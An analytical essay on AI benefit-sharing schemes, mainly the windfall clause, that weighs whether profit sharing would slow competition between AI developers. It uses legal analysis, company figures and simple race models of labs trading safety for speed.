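# Windfall clauses, profit caps and benefit sharing in AI: do they change how companies compete?

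## The objection that sharing profits leaves the race in place

Benefit sharing in artificial intelligence (AI) means any arrangement that passes part of the gains from AI to people who do not own the companies that build it. Under a windfall clause, a company makes a binding promise to donate part of any extremely large profits it later earns from AI. A profit cap limits what an investor may receive, usually to a multiple of the amount invested. In other arrangements, a charity owns part of the company, or a state-owned public wealth fund (also called a sovereign wealth fund) holds shares on behalf of citizens.

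Most of the money these schemes would divide does not exist yet. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, put OpenAI's losses at $5 billion and its value at $300 billion. A year later, *Bernie Sanders' AI "sovereign wealth fund"* (Blake, 2026) put the company's value above $850 billion. Investors who pay such prices are betting on future profits, so a promise about those profits costs a company little at first but might cost it a great deal later.

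Critics on the left argue that these measures only settle how to divide the money afterwards, and leave in place both private ownership and the pressure on companies to get ahead of each other.

In an AI race, each developer gains by being first, and so has reason to move faster or spend less on safety. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is one example. In the first version of its safety policy, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It released a substantially different version on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that the pledge to pause had been removed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The reasoning in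 the new policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, is that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if one developer stopped and the others went on.

### Cash-flow rights and control rights

An ordinary share in a company gives its holder both cash-flow rights and control rights. Cash-flow rights entitle the holder to part of the company's profits or value, while control rights let the holder decide what the company does, for example by electing or removing directors. Lawyers can separate these rights. A company can issue non-voting shares, and a charity can hold the power to appoint directors while owning only a minority of the stock.

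A scheme can redistribute a great deal of money without changing any of a company's decisions. A windfall clause, for example, passes on cash but leaves the board's powers unchanged. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* makes the same point about state shareholding. It distinguishes who holds the stock and collects the wealth from who decides how the technology develops, and says the left has largely ignored the second question. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced the nonprofit's control rights and its financial stake separately. The nonprofit stayed in control of the business and also held equity then worth about $130 billion.

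### What the directors of a public benefit corporation must do

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. This legal form changes the standard directors must apply to their decisions, but it doesn't redistribute money or give anyone a new vote.

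Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the board must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. The test is lenient. A director meets it if the decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. At least every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement of how it has promoted the public benefit, but it need not publish that statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

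If a PBC's directors delay a model by six months for more safety tests and shareholders lose money as a result, the statute gives the directors good legal protection. Directors who skip the tests are protected nearly as well, provided they informed themselves first and had no conflict of interest.

Most people cannot do anything about it either. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty under these provisions to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. To sue to enforce the balancing requirement, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company trades on a national stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. For an unlisted company worth $850 billion, 2% is $17 billion. Listing on an exchange would cut the threshold to $2 million, which many more investors could meet, but the plaintiffs would still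 have to be shareholders. Unlike Delaware, Nevada gives its attorney general independent standing to sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

So the PBC form permits a company to slow down. It gives outsiders no means of making it do so.

### The profit-motive objection

In a 2021 interview excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang said that most fears about technology are really fears "about how capitalism will use technology" against us. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) applies this idea to the pace of AI development. It argues that companies choose to retrain their models constantly at the largest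 possible scale because of market incentives, not because the technology requires it.

Blaming market incentives for the race can easily lead to the objection that sharing AI profits leaves in place the private ownership and profit-seeking that cause it. But someone can blame those incentives and still see redistribution as part of the solution. The same essay, for example, recommends taxing and redistributing profits, along with a legal duty to stakeholders beyond the majority shareholders.

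The objection contains three claims, and they need separate treatment because a scheme can fall to one and survive another.

One argument is that ownership doesn't change. Blake, writing for the World Socialist Web Site about Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to put half the stock of the big AI companies into a public fund, says that the companies would remain in private hands, with the same executives and investors, and would still be driven by profit. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) holds that redirecting AI from financial to social ends "requires a change in ownership". The argument is correct about windfall clauses and profit caps, since neither transfers any votes. It is weaker when voting shares change hands, and the left disagrees about that case. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie's AI Wealth Fund Idea Don't Hold Up* (2026) defends public shareholding.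 Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) rejects it, arguing that investors fund AI to make skilled labour cheaper and that a public owner would inherit technology built for that purpose. If that argument is right, a change of owner would not be enough either, because the problem is what AI is for.

The most important claim for safety is that companies would still have an incentive to race if they shared their profits. Garrison Lovely's Jacobin article *Can Humanity Survive AI* (2024) describes companies that see themselves as racing to build the most powerful systems possible, "cutting corners on safety to win more market share". In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a summary of the article published in Obsolete, Lovely adds that the vast majority of AI spending goes into making systems more capable, autonomous and profitable, and that developers will become harder to rein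 in as their systems become more valuable. Brennan and colleagues attribute the incentive to the belief that bigger models are better. They argue that this belief suits the large technology companies because those companies already control the computing power, the data and the routes to market.

OpenAI once pledged that all returns above 100 times an investment would go to its nonprofit. In This Is Hell!'s interview *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Lovely objected that no mechanism ensured the nonprofit would share the money with the world. Such a cap also leaves investors with ample reason to want the company to win, since they can still earn up to 100 times what they put in.

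Sharing might even strengthen the incentive, by giving more people a reason to want the company to grow. Taylor presents this as a merit of OpenAI's structure, because the nonprofit's stake gains value as the company succeeds, so the nonprofit can spend more on philanthropy. Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, see the same mechanism as a danger. If the chipmaker Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, a public fund's holding in it would double, and they expect the fund's managers to support chip sales as zealously as any private investor. Their precedents are Norway's wealth fund, whose large stakes in oil companies do not seem to have made those companies greener, and American public pension funds. They assert both cases in a sentence or two, without figures, so the cases give reason for suspicion but don't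 measure the effect.

The remaining claim is that sharing profits wins public consent for the race. The labour journalist Hamilton Nolan makes this case most fully in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*. He argues that a fund that paid citizens out of AI stock would teach hundreds of millions of people to think as investors, who value profits even when they come from automating jobs or building ever more superintelligent systems. He says it could be the industry's greatest "public relations coup". Blake expects a public stake to give the companies "democratic" legitimacy just as mass layoffs turn opinion against them. Sanders and Schneier think AI billionaires are open to the idea because they expect to gain more from favourable policy than they give up in stock.

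These are predictions, and none of the three texts offers evidence on how people's views of a company change once they hold a small stake in it through the state. Nolan's best evidence is the union pension trustee, whose duty to earn a return can override the union's politics. But a trustee manages the money, unlike a citizen who receives an annual payment, so the effect seems more likely among officials who run a fund than among the public at large.

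### The rival explanation

Another account explains the race without reference to capitalism. On this view, rivalry itself causes the harm through a coordination failure. Whatever the competitors want, they all end up worse off when each makes its own best move.

Two labs, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100 to whichever finishes first. Each can test its system fully or skip the tests. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one skips, it wins for certain. Skipping also costs the lab that does it 20 in expected accidents. The average results are these:

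| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 80 |
| A skips | A 80, B 0 | A 30, B 30 |

A does better by skipping whatever B does. If B doesn't skip, A gets 80 instead of 50, and if B does, A gets 30 instead of 0. The same holds for B, so both labs skip and get 30 each, although they could have had 50 each. Neither can do better by changing course alone. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pledge follows the same reasoning.

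In the example, skipping raises a lab's expected prize by 50 (half of 100) at a cost of 20. If each lab must give away a fixed share of any prize and still bears its accident costs in full, sharing can remove the incentive to skip, contrary to the objection. Once the share passes 60%, the lab keeps less than 40 of the prize, so the expected gain from skipping falls below 20 and skipping is no longer worthwhile. The objection does hold if the lab instead gives away a fixed share of its profit after accident costs, because every number in the table then shrinks in proportion and skipping remains the better choice at any share below 100%.

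Now suppose that only 50 of the 100 is money, and the rest is prestige, military advantage, or a lab's conviction that the world is safer if it wins. Even if the labs gave away every dollar, skipping would still gain them 25 and lose them 20, so rivalry over the rest would still give them a reason to skip.

History offers some support for the view that competition in AI has motives besides profit. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) recounts how the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars of public money on its Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s, partly for military ends and partly out of anxiety about Japan, though commercial hopes also played a role. Case (2026) warns in *Nationalization*, published on the Communist Party USA's website, that putting AI under the control of one state risks reinforcing competition between nations.

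The AI Now Institute replies that talk of a race serves the companies. Industry used the idea of an arms race with China to argue against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill, and more recently the same idea has helped to justify subsidies. That is a good reason to distrust a company that says it has no choice but to race, though the company could still be right. Profit and rivalry also overlap as explanations, because if a lab that pauses loses customers and investors, profit is part of what the rivals are competing for. But if profit is the cause, removing it should end the race, whereas if rivalry is the cause, the race could continue between charities or governments.

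### Four questions for any scheme

A scheme's effect on the race depends on how much it reduces what a company and the people who run it would gain by finishing first instead of second, including whatever they want besides money. The size of the donation is a poor guide to that reduction.

A profit-sharing scheme might change who makes decisions by giving someone other than the investors the power to delay a product or remove a chief executive. Whether this changes how the company competes depends on what that person wants, since a new owner who depends on the dividends may make much the same decisions as the old one.

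A cap on returns could slow a company by putting off investors, because building the largest models takes enormous sums. Taylor wrote that closing OpenAI's reorganisation gave the company the ability to "keep pushing the frontier of AI". But a cap that binds only one company works like a unilateral pause, because investors can put their money into a rival instead.

A company may abandon a commitment that becomes a burden, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The Future of Life Institute (2026) found that Elon Musk's company xAI became a Nevada benefit corporation in April 2023 and quietly ended that status in May 2024, but was still describing itself to a court as a benefit corporation a year later. Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that OpenAI would ask the state attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement if its structure lowered the price of a share offering.

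A scheme that does well on the earlier questions will tend to do less well on this last one, because investors have more to gain from removing a scheme that takes more from them or slows their company more.

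## The windfall clause: what a signatory would owe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed a windfall clause in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *Windfall Clause*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. Researchers at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) later developed the idea into a draft policy. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out a payment schedule, a legal analysis and many objections to the proposal. The researchers say they are "not very confident" that companies should adopt it. OpenAI helped fund the work, and the lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, gave an OpenAI email address.

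The clause is a contract between a signatory, a company that builds or uses advanced AI, and a distributor, the body that will receive and spend the money. The signatory promises to pay part of its profit in any later year when that profit is very large compared with gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues treat profit before income tax of about 1% of GWP as the start of a windfall. The distributor promises something in return, such as publicising the donations, which makes the deal an ordinary binding contract. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that even a promise to give with nothing in return would bind the company, because American courts have long favoured enforcing promises to charities.

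The proposal has four public aims: to support people who lose their jobs to AI, to spread wealth that would otherwise go to a few shareholders, to smooth the economic transition, and to strengthen the norm that AI should benefit everyone. Slowing the AI race isn't one of them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) later formally analyzed the clause's effect on safety.

### The payment schedule

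The windfall function is the schedule that says how much a signatory owes at each level of profit. It works like income tax bands, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its band. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration:

| Profit as a share of GWP | Rate on profit in the band | The band in dollars, if GWP is $120 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $120 billion |
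| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $12 trillion |

In the proposal's worked example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit from AI in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion and 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion. It owes 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of the profit. Split equally among 8 billion people, that would be about $61 each.

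O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the schedule to meet six aims, including these four. Anyone should be able to work out what a company owes (transparency). The amount should depend on the size of the world economy (scale-sensitivity), because a profit that looks like a windfall today might be modest in a much richer world. Payments should be large enough to make a difference to problems like mass unemployment (adequacy). A company should also start paying small sums well before it earns a windfall (pre-windfall commitment), which would test the payment process while little is at stake and make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

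Incentive alignment, the fifth aim, means that a signatory should always be better off earning more. Suppose the 20% rate applied to all of a company's profit once it reached 1% of GWP. In the 2060 example, the bill would jump at that point from $24 billion to $536 billion, giving the company good reason to keep its profit below that threshold. With bands, the company keeps at least half of every extra dollar before tax. The last aim, competitiveness, means that signing should not leave a company much weaker than rivals that haven't signed. The rates therefore stay at or near zero until a company is enormously successful.

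Incentive alignment and competitiveness make the clause easier to sign, but they also preserve most of the reward for winning. The company in the example keeps $4.5 trillion. Even a company that earned all of world output would give away only 47% of it. In the earlier two-lab example, skipping safety tests stopped being worthwhile only when the labs had to give away more than 60% of the prize. The illustrative rates never reach that level, and steeper rates would make companies less willing to sign.

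### What Nvidia and the AI labs would owe

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco, the state-owned oil company, was the only firm whose estimated profits exceeded 0.1% of gross world product. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, had made about 0.06%. Nvidia's profits have since exceeded 0.1%.

Nvidia made about $226 billion after tax in the four quarters that ended on 25 October 2026. It reported net income of $120.1 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, and a company filing puts the first nine months at $77.1 billion, which leaves $43.0 billion for the last quarter. It made $58.3 billion and $59.7 billion in the next two quarters, and Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives $65.3 billion for the quarter after that. Nvidia expects a tax rate of 16% to 18% this fiscal year, so its profit before tax over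 the four quarters was roughly $270 billion.

If GWP is $120 trillion, Nvidia would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of profit and 1% of the other $150 billion. That is $1.5 billion, or less than 0.6% of its profit. Xinhua reports that Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the latest quarter. The GWP figure is approximate, but an error of $10 trillion would change the bill by just $100 million. Nvidia would have to earn more than four times as much as it does now to reach the 20% band.

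OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing. A company starts to owe money only when its annual pre-tax profit reaches about $120 billion, and OpenAI was still making losses when the AI Now Institute reported on it in 2025. A lab that spends its revenue on researchers and computing power has no windfall to share. Google DeepMind's position would be different if its parent company signed, because the illustrative function counts a group's entire profit, including what it earns from search advertising.

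O'Keefe and colleagues call basing payments on a company's stock market value an especially promising variation on the schedule. A company can't easily push that value down without upsetting its shareholders. The drawback they point out is that the company might have to pay in a year when it made no profit. For the race that could be an advantage, because labs could have to pay while they were still competing. But they would also lose cash when they most needed it, which would give them more reason to refuse.

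### Why a company might sign

The offer to companies depends on the clause being cheap when they sign. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of making the $5 trillion profit by 2060, and assume that it would then owe $488 billion every year for ever. They take off 10% for each year of delay and multiply by the 1% chance to get a present cost of $649 million. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $414 million that year (again in 2010 dollars). The usual way to discount at 10% is to divide by 1.1 for each year, which gives about $1.1 billion, still a small sum for a large technology company.

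The result depends heavily on how likely the windfall is and how soon it might come. If a firm had a 10% chance of earning the same profits starting in ten years, the present cost would be about $207 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues called their project time-sensitive because a firm that already expects a windfall is less likely to promise to share it.

Waiting would also weaken the legal case. Delaware companies may make reasonable gifts to charity, and the state's courts take some guidance from the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, which is 10% of taxable income. Payments under a triggered clause could exceed that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge a grant of stock options. Investors valued Facebook at $100 million in 2005, and later that year the company gave Mark Zuckerberg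 options that eventually yielded more than $5.3 billion before tax. The argument weakens as the windfall gets closer, because the expected cost of the promise rises. As public benefit corporations, OpenAI and Anthropic might have more freedom to make such a promise than an ordinary company.

In return for the promise, a signatory can expect goodwill from customers and employees. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. They also expect signatories to gain political protection. Governments may be less inclined to seize a company or tax it heavily if it has promised to share its gains, and other countries would object if the host country nationalised it. They describe the benefit as "dampening harmful public antagonism for a small (expected) cost".

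Proponents of the windfall clause cite Union Minière du Haut-Katanga as a historical precedent. This mining company in the Belgian Congo made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government money for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

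Nolan and Blake fear this kind of bargain. O'Keefe and colleagues present public consent as a reason to sign. They also consider it a public benefit, because people with a secure income may be less likely to demand drastic measures. Their evidence comes mostly from ordinary corporate philanthropy, so it offers little basis for predicting how voters would react to a promise that might never pay out.

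The clause's proponents concede the critics' point about ownership, that it shares profits from AI but "does not distribute control of it". Even a version that paid in stock would use non-voting shares. The proponents leave open who should control advanced AI.

### Taxing the windfall instead

A government could tax the windfall instead. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that a tax has more democratic legitimacy and that companies might comply with it more reliably. They recommend that a well-designed global tax replace the clause if one is ever created. In defense of the clause, they argue that national taxes would mostly benefit citizens of the few countries that host AI companies, and that a company already rich from AI would have the means to fight a new tax. In a short conference paper, also called *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) added that a clause only requires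 individual firms to agree, while tax reform requires a political majority.

A former equity analyst who writes as Larks challenged this in the comments on O'Keefe's *FHI Report* (2020), the forum post that announced the proposal. Larks thought the report was inconsistent because it said the clause would not stop governments from taxing the windfall but also offered the clause to companies as a way to avoid such taxes. O'Keefe answered that a clause can't legally prevent a tax but probably makes one less likely. If so, some of the money the clause raises would replace taxes that governments might otherwise have collected.

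The clause could also conflict with corporate tax. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, pointed out that the clause counts profit before tax, while American law normally limits the deduction for donations to 10%. If a government responded to advanced AI by sharply raising corporate taxes, the tax and the donation together could exceed 100% of extra profit. A signatory would then lose money by earning more, contrary to the aim of aligning incentives. Larks proposes counting profit after tax instead.

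### Investors and innovation

Investors who dislike the clause can put their money into a rival that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern, partly because the more public-spirited company might then lose the race. They suggest paying the distributor in shares instead of cash, and letting the company issue new preferred shares with a stronger claim on the windfall.

Larks replied in the comments on *FHI Report* that paying in shares instead of cash makes little difference. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by issuing $1 billion of stock, and a company that owes stock can buy the same amount back. Exempting new shares would reassure new investors, but it would also make the clause easy to escape. Founders could sign, raise exempt capital until the original shares made up about 1% of the company, and then buy those shares back.

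O'Keefe said that later feedback favoured a different design, in which the company issues shares at signing and a trust holds them. The shares would have little value at that point and rank behind every other claim. This would fix the recipient's claim early, but it would not answer Larks's more basic objection that investors value a company by its future cash, so a promise to give away a fixed part of that cash lowers the value whatever form the payment takes. The loss would be small while a windfall seemed remote and would grow as the company approached one.

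The clause might also discourage the signatory itself from investing. Larks gave the example of a moderately risky project that returns 20% before tax. If the windfall payment is not tax-deductible, a 50% payment and corporate tax of about 25% reduce the return to 5%, which is probably less than the company pays for its capital. O'Keefe accepted that the clause would reduce innovation somewhat, but thought its benefits probably outweighed that loss.

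People who worry about the AI race may welcome less investment in AI. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly write that stronger incentives to innovate aren't always good if the public bears much of the harm. Larks objected that high profit is not itself a harm, so a charge on profit is a poor way to discourage dangerous work. O'Keefe agreed that the charge was imperfect and compared it to a fuel tax that pays for road repairs, which roughly tracks the damage without measuring it.

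One weakness of the comparison is that drivers pay fuel tax as they wear out the road, while a lab would pay years after it took its risks, and only if it succeeded. A lab that caused a disaster before it made large profits would owe nothing under the clause.

O'Keefe also suggested that executives and engineers might care a great deal about being the first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. If so, they may keep working even when they stand to earn less, which helps answer the worry about innovation. It also means that taking some of the money would do little to slow them down.

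### Evasion and breach

A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would look for ways to avoid paying, and O'Keefe and colleagues consider three. The company could move its profits to a subsidiary or a parent company, so they would have the clause bind the parent and count the whole group's profits. It could pay the money out as dividends first, but the law allows companies to pay dividends only from what is left after their liabilities, which would include a binding debt to the distributor. Or it could sell its AI to a company that hasn't signed the clause. They answer that the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would lose unless the buyer paid at least what the technology was worth to the seller.

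That last answer is weakest for an early sale. A lab could sell promising but unproven technology for $100 billion and owe nothing, because that is below the lowest threshold at today's GWP. The buyer would then keep any windfall.

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike doubted that any drafting could hold a signatory to the clause when so much money was at stake. In a critique written in 2020 and posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* (2022), Leike argued that a hypothetical signatory with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for a single year. Even if the drafters had spent $10 million making the clause watertight, the company could outspend them by a million to one. Leike compared this with the libel case that McDonald's brought against two campaigners over flyers. The campaigners spent about £30,000 and the company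 reportedly spent several million dollars, a ratio of less than 1,000 to one.

Leike's admittedly made-up figures assume a much harsher clause than the illustrative one, which would take about $2 trillion of an $11 trillion profit at today's gross world product. A commenter also replied that once a company has hired excellent lawyers and examined all the evidence, spending more on the case doesn't help much. The distributor would also have a great deal to gain by going to court, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the signatory pay the distributor's legal fees. They are less confident about a company powerful enough to bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. Among other things, they suggest giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the signatory in litigation.

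The company might also decide to break the contract openly. A law student argues in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* that this could be cheaper under English law, because the company is certain to pay if it performs the contract but may owe damages or nothing if it breaches. Courts generally value a loss at the date of the breach and ignore possible losses they regard as "remote speculation". A judge might well take that view of a claim that a lab is about to earn 1% of world output.

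A court can instead order the company to keep its promise, a remedy called specific performance. But English courts won't do so if the recipient gave nothing in return, if damages would be adequate, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with an innocent third party. So if the company sold the technology early, the distributor might be unable to obtain it.

The law student proposes several repairs. Experts chosen in advance could set the damages instead of a judge. The contract could state that a windfall is not remote speculation, though the student thinks a court would probably strike this out as a penalty. The company could also promise a unique class of shares, which English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over. The argument applies mainly to a breach before the windfall arrives. Once audited accounts show the profit, the amount owed is simple to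 calculate.

O'Keefe and colleagues concentrated on a different legal risk, that shareholders might sue to stop the payments. They conclude that Delaware courts would be very unlikely to override the distributor's contractual rights, and that shareholders would normally have only three years from signing to bring a challenge. The company itself therefore looks like a much bigger threat to the clause than its shareholders.

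### Who would direct the money

Larks argued in 2023 that a clause could make the race worse by increasing the prize for the person who runs the winning company. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company and a clause takes half its profit. The founder's personal share falls from 10% of the profit to 5%, but if management chooses the recipients, the founder also gains influence over the 50% given away. A chief executive with political ambitions may value that influence nearly as much as personal wealth.

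The size of the clause doesn't matter to this argument. Each dollar donated costs a founder with a 10% stake 10 cents, so the founder gains if directing that dollar is worth more to them than 10 cents of personal income. A hired chief executive with a smaller stake gives up even less per dollar. The clause also makes losing worse for rival executives who own shares in the winner through their savings, because they would receive less and would see the winner spend enormous sums on causes they might oppose.

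A commenter replied that the chief executive wouldn't control the money, because O'Keefe and colleagues propose sending it to an independent body. That answers Larks's objection if the full proposal is adopted. But O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest allowing firms "some influence over how the windfall is spent" to win their support, and a company that signed before naming a distributor would have wide discretion over who received the money. Larks proposes fixing the beneficiaries in advance. If every company chose the same ones, finishing first would bring no extra power to direct the donations.

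### No signatories, and a trust without a windfall

There is no public record of any AI company signing a windfall clause. In 2023 Larks knew of no company that had made such a commitment and set up a legally binding trust to receive the money. O'Keefe and colleagues had cited OpenAI's profit cap as a related precedent, but the cap was not tied to world output.

O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three possible distributors. The first is a fund run by experts, who would make grants to the most effective projects for human welfare. The second is a fund that would use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. The third is a "Windfall Trust", with every living person as an equal beneficiary. This trust might buy the AI company or its assets, which would return some of the donated money to investors. The purchase could give the trust control as well as money, but O'Keefe and colleagues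 mention it only as something that might make the clause more attractive to companies.

An organisation called the Windfall Trust now exists, and it began with a purpose close to the one in the report. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, a page for a recorded talk by Anna Yelizarova, describes an entity that would hold windfall clause payments on behalf of all humanity and pay a basic income, starting with the poorest people. Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* gives the trust's aim as a global safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI.

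The Windfall Trust now mainly advises on policy. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls it a "policy accelerator" that helps governments and societies prepare for the economic effects of AI. The trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents its atlas of policy options as a starting point for governments that have no plan for large-scale disruption. In July 2026 the trust helped to run a workshop in Washington for 46 people from AI labs, trade unions and other organisations, according to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*. It still promotes payments to everyone, and argues for a global dividend system in *The Missing Institution*.

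## Models of a race with a shared prize

Whether sharing the gains from AI would slow a race depends first on what the company has to share. The profit-motive objection is right if the company gives away a fixed share of its profit after all costs. As in the earlier two-lab example, this shrinks every plan's payoff by the same proportion, so the most profitable plan stays the same.

A levy on the prize makes some of the spending on winning it not worthwhile if the company can't deduct that spending. The company still pays the full cost of its researchers and chips but keeps only part of what they bring in.

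### A contest between two firms

In one model, two firms compete for a prize worth 100. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending, so a firm that spends 30 against a rival's 10 wins three times out of four. Economists have long modelled competition this way. In *Racing to Ruin*, a study of firms that develop a dangerous technology, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace this type of contest to Tullock (1980).

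If a firm spends x and its rival spends y, the firm's expected profit is 100x/(x + y) − x. Spending one more unit adds 100y/(x + y)² to its expected prize, and the firm keeps spending until that gain falls to 1, the cost of the unit. Both firms reason the same way, so they spend the same amount. The gain is then 100/(4x), which equals 1 when x is 25. Together the firms spend 50, half the value of the prize, and each has an even chance of winning and an expected profit of 25.

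If the winner must give away half the prize, each firm competes for 50 instead of 100 and spends 12.5 instead of 25. If the firms give away half their profit after deducting what they spent, each still spends 25.

| Rule | Each firm spends | Each firm's expected profit | Expected donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Half the prize, spending not deductible | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Half the profit, spending deductible | 25 | 12.5 | 25 |

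The firms do equally well under either levy, but the levy on the prize halves their race spending and doubles the donation.

The last row assumes that the loser gets back half of what it spent. But a company that loses an AI race may have no profit to deduct its spending from. If only the winner can deduct its spending, each firm spends 20.

A windfall clause would probably fall in this range. It applies to each year's profit separately, so a lab's losses during the race wouldn't reduce what it owed later unless the contract let it carry them forward. But the lab could deduct the windfall year's salaries and computing costs, along with depreciation on data centres it had built earlier.

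If only one firm signs, it does much worse than its rival. A firm that has pledged half the prize spends 11.1, while a rival that has pledged nothing spends 22.2. Total spending still falls, from 50 to 33.3, but the signatory wins only one time in three. Its expected profit drops from 25 to 5.6, while the rival's rises to 44.4.

### Trading safety for speed

The only harm in this contest is the money firms waste. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams get ahead by skimping on safety. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its project succeeds rather than causing a disaster.

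Each team values a disaster at 0 and its own success at 1. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, so a team with zero enmity doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and both have an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.3. Overtaking is worth almost 0.3 to the follower, because its safety level is also its probability of getting the full prize. Staying behind is worth 0.25, a 50% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. So the follower chooses the lower safety level and overtakes.

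The leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without giving the follower a reason to overtake. At 0.4, the follower would have to go below 0.2 to overtake, which is worth no more to it than staying behind (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

In this example the race ends in disaster 60% of the time, although the leader would have chosen complete safety if it had been alone. Either a lead of 0.5 or an enmity of 0.2 would remove the danger.

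Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to take fewer safety precautions to stay ahead. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero if the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, about 19% if each knows only its own, and about 23% if they know everyone's.

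### Adding a pledge

Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack added a windfall clause to this race in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. The winner donates a share t of the prize. Firms may also care about what the donation achieves, so the model includes donation enmity, d, which measures how much less a firm values a donated dollar than one it keeps. At d = 0 the firm values both equally, and at d = 1 it places no value on the donated dollar.

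A successful winner keeps 1 − t of the prize and also values the donation, so its payoff is 1 − td. The loser values the donation equally and has less reason to resent the winner, because the winner keeps less. The gap between their payoffs therefore shrinks from e, the original enmity, to e(1 − t). The new level of enmity is this gap divided by the winner's payoff, or e(1 − t)/(1 − td).

With a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a donation enmity of 0.2, the results are these:

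| Share pledged | Enmity after the pledge | Winner's safety | Expected value to the leader | Expected value to the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| about 0.65 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

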